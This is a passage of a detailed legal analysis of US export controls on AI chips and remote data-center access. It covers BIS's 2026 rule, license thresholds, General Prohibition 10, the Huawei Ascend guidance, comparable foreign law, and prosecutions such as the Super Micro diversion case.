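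If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides" the seller with knowledge. The seller can still resolve the red flag before shipping, for example by getting the information elsewhere, but it cannot treat silence as a reason to think that no license is needed. The presumption also applies to an operator that is willing to help but has promised its customers confidentiality, because it is "unable" to provide the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that many existing contracts for data center capacity may not give companies the information they now need.

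The checks also protect a careful seller if the operator lied. Section 744.24 applies only to a seller with knowledge, so a seller that collected credible records and found no restricted tenant has a defense.

A seller that ships without a license must also warn the buyer. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e). According to Jones Day, the seller must state in the notice that providing restricted companies with computing power above the threshold requires a license, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must get it. The National Law Review adds that the seller must tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The notice makes the buyer responsible for later changes. BIS can also use it as evidence if an operator that received it claims not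 to have known the law.

Sellers cannot avoid these duties by selling the GPUs inside a foreign product. The EAR's "de minimis" provisions normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US content, but Section 744.24 denies this exemption to anyone in the supply chain who knows the product will end up in the restricted use. A Korean server with Nvidia GPUs is then treated like an American one.

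### The data center operator

When an operator starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, it makes a transfer (in-country) and needs a license. Whoever holds the equipment or is responsible for it must get the license, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

Suppose an operator in Osaka bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for Japanese universities. Some of the universities leave, and the operator offers 700 of the GPUs to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those GPUs total 11,082,400 TPP, so the operator needs no license under section 744.24. If the subsidiary later asks for 60 more, the total would rise to 12,032,320, and the operator would need a license before agreeing. Many cloud services add machines automatically when a customer's workload grows, so an operator that doesn't set a limit could cross the threshold without anyone deciding to. Herbert Smith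 Freehills Kramer concludes that operators will need to reliably measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

Like the seller, the operator needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has knowledge. The operator would find it harder than the seller to deny knowledge, because it signs the contracts, sends the bills and keeps the connection logs. Its difficulty is with customers that rent the machines out again.

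WilmerHale notes that the rule contains no exception for foreign data centers that US companies run. A US cloud company whose site in Malaysia received its chips under the exception for US companies would still need a license to give a Chinese company access to 800 H100s there. Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

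### The tenant

A tenant that only rents computing power does not hold the chips, so section 744.24 ordinarily does not require it to get a license. The control exists because of the restricted company, but the seller or the operator must get the license. Other provisions of the EAR determine whether the tenant is liable in some other way.

Tenants that are not restricted can also trigger the license requirement. BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a restricted company if the data center's customer trains AI models for that company, takes part in training them, or supplies it with models. For example, a Singapore startup with local owners might rent 800 H100s in Japan to train a model for a bank in Shanghai. The operator would need a license if it knew about the bank, even if no one at the bank logged in to the data center.

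Supplying models is the broadest of these activities. Many AI companies run their models on rented chips and sell access to customers in many countries. If some of a tenant's customers are Chinese, the data center operator has to ask the tenant who they are, and perhaps how much of the computing power serves them, because only the tenant can answer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite their contracts to make tenants disclose this, and some tenants to rewrite their contracts with their own customers.

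A reseller's duties are less clear. BIS says that the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain the license. A reseller owns no hardware, but if it leases a block of machines and decides who uses them, BIS could argue that the reseller makes the transfer.

### Recommender systems

BIS made an exception for restricted companies that use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system". This is software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the next video on a social media app. A system that generates new content does not qualify. BIS made the exception because it believes recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Whoever relies on the exception has to file a report with BIS.

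The definition covers only systems that companies design and use exclusively for recommendations. This condition is hard to meet with GPUs, because the same machines that rank videos can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exception has to be confident that its tenant never does such training, even though the operator may see little of what runs on the machines.

BIS describes the exception as a limit on the new control. If the exception does not also apply to the older control in section 744.23, a Chinese retailer that is the main user of a data center could qualify for the exception and the supplier could still be liable under the older control.

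### Data centers in the United States

Section 744.24 covers chips destined for data centers in "any destination worldwide", but chips installed in the United States fall outside it because nobody has exported them. BIS also refers to the "foreign data center" and to data centers outside the United States.

BIS wrote the rule as a control on chips, so it covers a rental only when the chips are abroad. The government would need authority over the rental service itself to cover domestic rentals.

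### Does the rule cover the United Arab Emirates?

Law firms list different countries as subject to the new license requirement. Holland & Knight includes the United Arab Emirates, along with Malaysia and the four others that BIS considers likely routes for diversion. It also describes an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. WilmerHale, Jones Day and Morrison Foerster name only the other five countries, as does BIS in its summary of the rule.

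The explanation is probably that the UAE already had such a requirement. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, which gets favorable treatment. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted buyers on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies and US companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). The November 2026 rule changed the section of the EAR that contains destination requirements, so Holland & Knight may have counted a carried-over requirement as new.

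A supplier needs a license to send AI chips to a UAE buyer that is not on the approved list. If the buyer is on the list, the supplier does not need a license for the destination, but section 744.24 still applies. G42 could not rent 800 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company without a license from BIS.

### The 50 percent test, and two data centers that show the difference

In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, the explanation that comes before the legal text, BIS reads the word "for" in section 744.23 broadly. It counts chips as "for" a restricted company if that company buys them, directly or through others, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

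The Section 744.24 test depends on how much computing power restricted companies get, while the 50 percent test depends on one company's share of the data center. A small data center can therefore pass the first test and fail the second, and a large one can do the opposite.

If a single Chinese company rents all 500 H100s in a data center, its 7,916,000 TPP is about two thirds of the threshold, so section 744.24 does not apply. But the company is the data center's only user, so on BIS's reading the chips are "for" that company, and the supplier needed a license under section 744.23 if it knew this.

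If a data center with 10,000 H100s rents 800 of them to the same company, the company has 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the threshold of section 744.24. It has only 8 percent of the site's computing power, so section 744.23 does not apply unless the company had some other role, such as buying the chips.

| H100s at the site | Rented to one restricted company | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site | License under 744.24? | License under 744.23, as BIS reads it? |
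|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 7,916,000 | 100% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 800 | 12,665,600 | 8% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11,082,400 | 35% | No | No |
| 800 | 800 | 12,665,600 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

*"Yes" assumes that the supplier has knowledge of the tenant and its use.*

A company that rents 700 of 2,000 GPUs avoids both controls. If it did the same at ten unlinked sites, it would have 7,000 H100s, or 110,824,000 TPP, more than nine times the threshold. It would have trouble training one large model across them, because the sites would need a connection that might make them "linked". It could more easily run finished models for its customers, because the sites would not have to share anything.

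### The 100 servers in Japan

The last row of the table shows the hypothetical sale to Japan. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company uses all 800 GPUs, so the sale meets both the 12 million TPP threshold and the 50 percent test. Which party broke the rules depends on the order of events and what each knew.

Suppose the server maker plans to ship in December 2026, and the operator has already promised all the machines to the reseller. The server maker has to ask the operator about its customer checks. The operator knows the reseller's name but not who the reseller's customers are, so it is "unable to provide" enough information. The server maker should then hold the shipment until it learns more, or apply for a license. If it ships anyway, BIS presumes that it knew about the subsidiary, and the server maker has committed a violation.

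The result changes if the reseller gave the operator a convincing but false customer list, and the operator passed it on to the server maker. If the server maker checked the list and saw nothing wrong, it lacked knowledge and needed no license. The operator has the same defense, though BIS will look through its logs and payment records for signs that it knew the list was false.

In a third version, the operator finds the reseller only after the servers arrive. The server maker has met its duties if it checked the operator's customers before shipment and sent the notice. If the operator has knowledge, it then needs a license before the subsidiary gets access. It is less clear that BIS can use the presumption against the operator. The presumption, as the National Law Review quotes it, applies when a data center keeps silent toward its supplier. A reseller's silence toward the data center would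 be an ordinary red flag, and BIS would have to argue that the operator consciously disregarded it.

With 94 servers, the subsidiary would stay under the threshold. The server maker and the operator would then risk liability only under section 744.23, and that liability would depend on whether BIS's reading of the section is correct.

In the Malaysian version, a license for the shipment would cover only the use described in the application, so the operator would need separate permission to serve the Chinese tenant if the application did not mention it. The operator would also need a license to sell one of its racks to another company in Malaysia, whatever the buyer wanted it for, unless the buyer had a US parent and the operator reported the sale.

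### May BIS control a rental without a new law?

BIS gets its powers over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to claim more than the Act clearly gives it, because it is regulating a service that foreign companies provide abroad as well as the export of chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have added a power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes BIS's support to suggest that it thought it needed the bill. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to write down a power they believe they already have.

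BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". The best argument for that description is that the rule requires a license for chips and never declares computing power to be an export. BIS has long controlled ordinary goods because of what the recipient will do with them, as with TE's wire for drones. The Act, like the EAR, counts a change of end use or end user as an in-country transfer. If a data center switches its GPUs from Japanese universities to a Chinese AI company, the use or the user has arguably changed, though the GPUs have not moved. On this view BIS can keep its 2009 opinion, because the tenant still receives no goods. Legal 500 similarly finds that the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

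How persuasive this argument is depends on the transaction. A seller that ships 800 H100s from California to Japan makes an export under any definition, and BIS can plausibly make the license depend on who will use them. The operator's case is harder because it only rents out machines it already owns. If every new customer were a new "end user" of the chips, every cloud company abroad would be making transfers constantly, and the 2009 opinion would have meant very little. BIS avoids this by counting only a change to a forbidden use as a transfer, but here the rental itself is the forbidden use.

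BIS's case is weakest against operators that were already renting to restricted companies before November 19. They have changed nothing since the rule took effect, so it is hard to see what transfer they have made. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition these operators' licenses would lift. BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions", which it could impose without proving a violation.

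A court may not decide these questions soon. Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A company would more likely raise these questions as a defense after BIS brought a case against it, and most companies settle. If a court does decide them, BIS's reading of the statute will carry less weight than it once did, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means.

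### Have these rentals been unlawful since 2023?

BIS claims that section 744.23 "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments to restricted companies. If so, suppliers have been breaking the law since 2023 whenever they knowingly sent chips without a license to a foreign data center whose main remote user was a Chinese company. The National Law Review reacted with disbelief, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past projects "significant but contestable".

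The word "for" gives BIS a serious argument. BIS could have required a license for chips sent "to" a Chinese company, so the broader word must cover something more. If a Chinese company orders a data center in Malaysia, pays for it in advance and uses every machine in it, most people would say the chips were for that company. The advisory opinions don't settle the matter, because they concern the provider's service to its customer, not a server maker's shipment of hardware. A server maker therefore could never have relied on them as permission to export.

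However, no one reading section 744.23 in 2023 could have found the 50 percent test in it. BIS first set out that number three years later, in a preamble. Chips can be "for" a company in many senses, and a supplier could reasonably have thought the word covered purchasing agents and front companies but not tenants. Legal 500 says that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to restricted countries.

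BIS's own conduct also weakens its claim. In May 2025, it warned that supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers might require a license, but it based that warning on weapons and military intelligence uses. If section 744.23 had already covered every data center with a Chinese company as its main user, BIS could have said so then without tying the warning to those uses.

Courts do not let agencies impose fines without fair warning. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rule on disposing of toxic chemicals, but threw out the fine because the company could not have predicted that reading. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its overtime rules, partly because the department had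 not challenged an industry's practice for decades and the new reading would have created large liabilities for past conduct. A company facing a BIS penalty over a 2024 rental could argue that it also lacked fair warning.

Its chances would depend on who bought the chips. A supplier that sold them through a front company for a Chinese buyer cannot claim it lacked notice, because section 744.23 plainly covers that sale. But a supplier that sold to an independent cloud company, knowing that a Chinese tenant used 60 percent of that company's capacity, has a good case that it had no notice the rule covered its sale.

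For shipments since November 19, 2026, suppliers can no longer say they lacked notice of BIS's reading, but they can still argue that it is wrong. This argument will matter most for the 500-GPU data center, which is too small for section 744.24 to apply. If BIS is wrong about the word "for", a supplier in Japan or Germany can send those GPUs to a data center that serves only one Chinese company, and rent them to that company, without a license under either section.

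## What is the recipient liable for?

The EAR apply to what a data center operator in Osaka does with American chips, even if it has no office, employees or bank account in the United States. Almost every prohibition in BIS's *Part 764*, the part of the EAR on enforcement, begins "No person may". BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a related provision about goods that reached Libya, says that the ban on dealing in unlawfully exported items covers everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

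Other governments have not always accepted that US export controls apply to foreign companies. States normally claim power over acts on their territory and over their own nationals, but a Malaysian company that sells a server to a Thai one is not a US national or acting on US territory. In 1982 the Reagan administration applied US controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honor the contracts anyway, and the US lifted the controls within months. The objection has mattered less in practice for AI chips, because most large data center operators want to be able to buy the next generation.

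### Violations a buyer or user can commit

An operator that resells or moves its servers becomes the supplier for that step. If the Malaysian operator in the hypothetical sale sends ten servers to a site in Thailand without a license, it violates section 764.2(a) and is strictly liable, as the server maker was for the original shipment.

A recipient can also be liable for its part in someone else's violation. Section 764.2(b) forbids causing, aiding, inducing or permitting a violation. A Chinese company that orders servers through a front in Singapore causes an unlicensed export to China, even if the shipper believes the servers will stay in Singapore. A buyer that asks a seller to skip the license commits solicitation under section 764.2(c), even if the seller refuses. Section 764.2(d) covers conspiracy, so a buyer and a freight forwarder who agree to swap the labels on a shipment are liable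 before any chip moves.

Section 764.2(b) does not mention knowledge. Read literally, it could cover a Malaysian operator that placed an honest order with a US server maker that then forgot to get a license, since there would have been no shipment without the order. That would be harsh, and a court might read "cause" more narrowly, because the verbs around it, such as "abet" and "procure", suggest someone who knowingly takes part in a violation.

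Making a false statement is itself a violation under section 764.2(g). Giving a server maker a false end-use certificate is enough, even if the recipient never lied to BIS directly. BIS also treats every statement as continuing in effect, so whoever made it must tell BIS in writing immediately after receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed or may change. This test is stricter than the EAR's definition of knowledge. An operator that certified it had no Chinese customers can violate this duty by failing to notice what an ordinarily careful company would have noticed.

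Section 764.2(h) forbids any action taken with intent to evade the rules. A tenant would probably violate it by renting 800 H100s through two accounts under different names, so that each appeared to stay below the 12 million TPP threshold. A tenant that openly rents 700 H100s has a good argument that it is complying with the threshold, not evading it.

These provisions matter most for tenants, which ordinarily do not need a license under section 744.24. If an operator knowingly gives a Chinese company too much computing power, the operator commits the violation, and a tenant that also knows has helped commit it. But if the tenant deceived the operator, the operator lacked knowledge and needed no license under that section. The operator then committed no violation, so it is hard to say that the tenant "caused" one. BIS would have to charge the tenant with making false statements or with evasion.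 The tenant could reply that renting computing power is not an activity subject to the EAR, as BIS's 2009 opinion suggests. That reply is weaker against an evasion charge, because section 764.2(h) covers "any other action".

### General Prohibition 10, step by step

General Prohibition 10 makes later dealings in an item unlawful because of an earlier or planned violation. It appears in part 736 of the EAR and, in nearly the same words, in section 764.2(e). Congress also put it in the Export Control Reform Act, in a passage reproduced in vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*. BIS has to show four things:

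1. The item is subject to the EAR.
2. Someone has violated the export rules in connection with the item, is about to, or intends to.
3. The accused party knew this.
4. With that knowledge, the party sold, bought, ordered, financed, stored, used, lent, moved, concealed, disposed of or serviced the item, or dealt with it in another listed way.

Suppose an operator in Bangkok buys 50 used H100 servers from a Malaysian company that imported them without a license in December 2026. The servers are subject to the EAR, and the server maker violated the rules by shipping them to Malaysia. General Prohibition 10 can apply to the Bangkok operator even though it had no part in that shipment. If the operator knew about the missing license when it bought the servers, the purchase was a violation, and so is every later act on the list.

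If the operator learns of the violation six months after installing the servers, it did not violate General Prohibition 10 by buying them, but it would by continuing to use them. Selling the servers or moving them to another building would also be a violation, so the operator needs BIS's permission even to get rid of them.

Under the 2010 edition of the EAR (GPO, 2010), no license exceptions apply to General Prohibition 10. The regulations also bar a company from relying on a license after receiving notice that BIS has suspended or revoked it.

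The list of forbidden acts can cover parties that never handle a chip. According to Hughes Hubbard, BIS warned banks in October 2024 that they can violate the EAR by financing a transaction that violates it. A tenant that runs programs on GPUs it knows arrived unlawfully is arguably "using" them, which is forbidden separately from buying them. The tenant could therefore be liable even if, as BIS holds, a tenant does not receive an item.

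For years BIS mostly applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that had reported their own violations, according to Peter Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that such a company had to stop dealing with the goods until BIS's enforcement office gave it a waiver. BIS used the rule more aggressively after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of the EAR and warned that anyone, anywhere, who serviced them risked penalties. With the list public, mechanics and fuel suppliers could no longer claim they had no reason to suspect those planes.

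### Can using a Huawei chip be a violation?

On May 13, 2025, BIS applied the same method to Chinese chips. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, BIS presumes that the prohibition applies to any chip that meets the limits in 3A090 if a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country developed or produced it. BIS's examples are Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

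BIS reasons that Chinese designers of such chips probably used US software, or that a foundry probably made the chips on equipment derived from US technology. Under the foreign direct product rules, the chips are then subject to the EAR even if they never leave China. Sending the design files to the foundry and sending the finished chips back to the designer would each have needed a license. A company on the Entity List may also have taken part, which could require a separate license. Unless BIS granted those licenses, someone probably violated the EAR in making the chip. A buyer that has read the guidance is aware of that high probability, which counts as knowledge.

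A user's liability thus depends on what happened at a factory before the user bought the chip. BIS tells buyers to ask their supplier to confirm that BIS authorized both the transfer of production technology to the foundry and the delivery of the chip from the foundry. Hughes Hubbard concludes that data centers already running such chips would have to stop until they had that confirmation or obtained authorization. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyze what it can do, for example by taking it apart.

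BIS's original press release was more categorical than the guidance. It said that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). BIS soon removed the phrase, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated release to May 16. The updated release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), mentions only "the risks of using" Chinese chips.

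BIS claims the same geographic reach after the revision. The guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and lists fines and imprisonment as possible penalties. The revision did correct an overstatement, because BIS had shown that unlawful production was likely, not that every Ascend chip was unlawful.

China's commerce ministry said the "discriminatory nature" of the guidance had not changed, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). On May 21 it warned that anyone who helps enforce the US restrictions may violate Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). A multinational with Ascend servers in Shanghai therefore risks a US penalty if it keeps using them and a Chinese penalty if it switches them off because of the guidance.

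American lawyers have objected to how far BIS extends the prohibition. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups that most activities connected to such a chip would raise a problem, including supplying a part that someone else will build into a server with an Ascend chip, or updating software that supports the chip. He finds the legal basis for this unclear, because the supplier of a power unit or a cable is arguably not using or servicing the chip, which is the item with the tainted history. His argument is stronger than BIS's for ordinary parts, but an update written to make an Ascend chip run better is closer to servicing it.

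BIS must also still prove that a violation happened. The guidance can make a buyer aware of a high probability of a violation, but it cannot establish that one occurred. In a case over an Ascend chip, BIS would have to show how Huawei or its foundry broke the rules, and a buyer could win if no one had. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter addressed to a whole industry. The effect on companies is similar, but an "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement under a power written into the EAR, while the Ascend guidance only states what BIS believes about the chips. Unlike the guidance, the presumption against foundries is part of the regulations.

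BIS's belief is well founded for Huawei, because the company has been on the Entity List since 2019 and few foundries can make advanced chips without American equipment. It is more doubtful for a small Chinese designer that is not listed. Either way, a buyer outside China is unlikely to get the production records that would settle the matter, so most will avoid the chips.

### Deceiving, careless and innocent recipients

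If the operator in Japan promises all 800 GPUs to a Chinese company's subsidiary and then signs a certificate that it has no Chinese customers, it has made a false statement and probably committed evasion. The reseller that arranged the deal may be guilty of conspiracy. Either also faces criminal charges if it knew that the conduct was unlawful. A buyer that deceives its supplier can be the only criminal in the chain, because the supplier's ignorance does not excuse the buyer that caused it.

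A careless operator might instead accept the reseller's customer list without checking it. General Prohibition 10 does not apply in that case, because carelessness is not awareness of a high probability of a violation. But if the reseller's invoices named the Chinese parent and no one at the operator read them, BIS could charge the operator with failing to correct its certificate. The operator would then face a civil penalty, not prison.

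A hospital that buys a used server from an established dealer, with nothing suspicious in the price or paperwork, is an innocent recipient and commits no violation by buying or running it. If the hospital later learns from BIS, the police or a reliable news report that the server left the United States illegally, it has to stop using the machine and ask BIS what it may do with it. If US authorities can seize the server, they can also seek its forfeiture, which would permanently transfer ownership to the government. The hospital could then lose what it paid, even if it did nothing wrong.

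Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups will find it hard to present themselves as innocent buyers. BIS restated the headquarters test in May 2026. Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

### When the recipient is beyond the reach of a court

BIS can fine a foreign company but may have no way to collect. Courts seldom enforce another country's penalties. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. The US government therefore relies on its control over supply.

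The Commerce Department's main tool against recipients is the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with Treasury where appropriate, can add a company by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It can request removal in writing, but the committee must approve the request unanimously.

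In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, over its alleged role in China's military modernization. It also listed Sophgo, the chip designer whose TSMC order reportedly led to the component in Huawei's processor. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and several subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server maker. BIS had listed Inspur itself two years earlier.

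BIS can issue a denial order against a company as a penalty for a violation, or temporarily to prevent a violation it considers imminent. According to BIS, an order can suspend the company's existing licenses and stop it from receiving, or benefiting from, any export of items subject to the EAR. Anyone who supplies the company in breach of the order commits a separate violation. A temporary order can take effect before the company has had a chance to respond.

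In April 2018 BIS activated a seven-year denial order against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE because it had made false statements about disciplining employees involved in earlier violations. Within a month the company, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operations had ceased. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

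Suppliers can also cut off a customer before the government does. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. A supplier can do this without evidence that would satisfy a court, and the customer can do little to contest it.

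China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "abusing export controls" when BIS added more Chinese companies to the Entity List in September 2025. The ministry is an interested party, but the procedural complaint is serious because the government can list a company without proving the alleged conduct, and listing also affects employees, customers and lenders who had no part in it. Esquel, a clothing group, sued BIS after the agency listed its Xinjiang subsidiary over alleged forced labor. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the listing, partly because Congress had exempted these decisions from ordinary judicial review.

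The defense of listing a company is that no foreign company has a right to American chips, and that refusing to sell is not a punishment. This is persuasive when BIS believes the company will misuse the next shipment. It is less persuasive when BIS uses a listing to penalize past conduct, since a fine for the same conduct would require a charge and the chance of a hearing. A listing can also be easy to evade. A company that uses a new name, as Cadence's customer did, may keep buying while an honest affiliate loses its suppliers.

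The Commerce Department plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### What the EU, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan punish

The European Union puts most of the burden on the exporter. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, goods that are not on the EU's control list still need authorization if a national authority has told the exporter that they may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported unlawfully. An exporter that is itself "aware" of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a license. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

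An exporter that is aware of a use covered by Article 4 of the EU regulation must ask the authorities whether it needs a license, whereas knowledge under section 744.24 of the US rules creates a license requirement directly. Article 4 also does not treat a Chinese company's commercial AI training as a forbidden use in itself. EU export law has no general equivalent of the US General Prohibition 10 that continues to apply to goods once they are abroad. A Malaysian company that resells German equipment may therefore break a promise it gave the German exporter, but it does not ordinarily violate the regulation.

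A Malaysian operator that sends servers on to China can violate Malaysian as well as US law. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or carry through the country any high-performance AI chip of US origin. The trade ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers unlisted goods and requires 30 days' notice when a company knows or reasonably suspects that they will be misused. The permit rule does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia, so it does not stop an operator from renting them out. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

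Singapore mainly punishes deception. Its government said in 2025 that it was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. Under its Penal Code, fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors have charged people with it for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end user. Singapore also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, according to the Korea Times. So a Singapore company that is open about a resale may violate the EAR without committing an offense at home, unless the goods are also on Singapore's own control list.

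Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get permission before sending "strategic high-tech commodities" abroad, to declare the end user and end use truthfully, and to get approval before changing either. As the Act stood in 2025, unauthorized shipment to a restricted area such as China was punishable by up to five years in prison. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted companies. Taiwanese prosecutors can therefore charge someone for diverting a server in breach of Taiwan's controls without showing that anyone violated the EAR.

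## Who has been held responsible so far?

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over smuggled AI chips, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Business Today reported. Most are dealers, brokers or owners of small companies, whom prosecutors accuse of buying servers under false pretenses and sending them to China. None of the 17 is a chip designer, a server maker, a data center operator or a Chinese company that ended up with the chips.

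Commerce also claimed that penalties in its export control cases had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. Those cases cover all kinds of goods, including the chip design software in the Cadence case, so the increase is a poor measure of enforcement over AI chips.

### Super Micro and OBON

The largest case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

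According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

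The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as the alleged recipient, but Alibaba denies this. Neither company is a defendant in the case.

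Prosecutors rely on the men's alleged efforts to hide the sales as evidence of what they knew. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of getting the holds lifted. It also accuses Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data center space.

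In August 2025 the team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

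The indictment charges each man with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan.

By mid-November 2026, Sun had pleaded guilty to those three conspiracies and to a fourth, conspiring to obstruct justice, according to a federal court filing cited in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge is due to sentence Sun on September 8, 2027. Under the plea agreement, Sun must give information and testify if prosecutors ask. Sun's testimony could become important evidence at Liaw's trial, though the plea does not establish that Liaw is guilty.

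### Dealers and front companies

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government.

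According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say Lui and others gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as their destination, but soon afterward a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. In 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies.

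Shipping to Malaysia did not require a license at the time, so prosecutors have to show that the servers were bound for China from the start. That makes the email and the bank records central to the case. Prosecutors also allege that Lui knew the chips were subject to export controls, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

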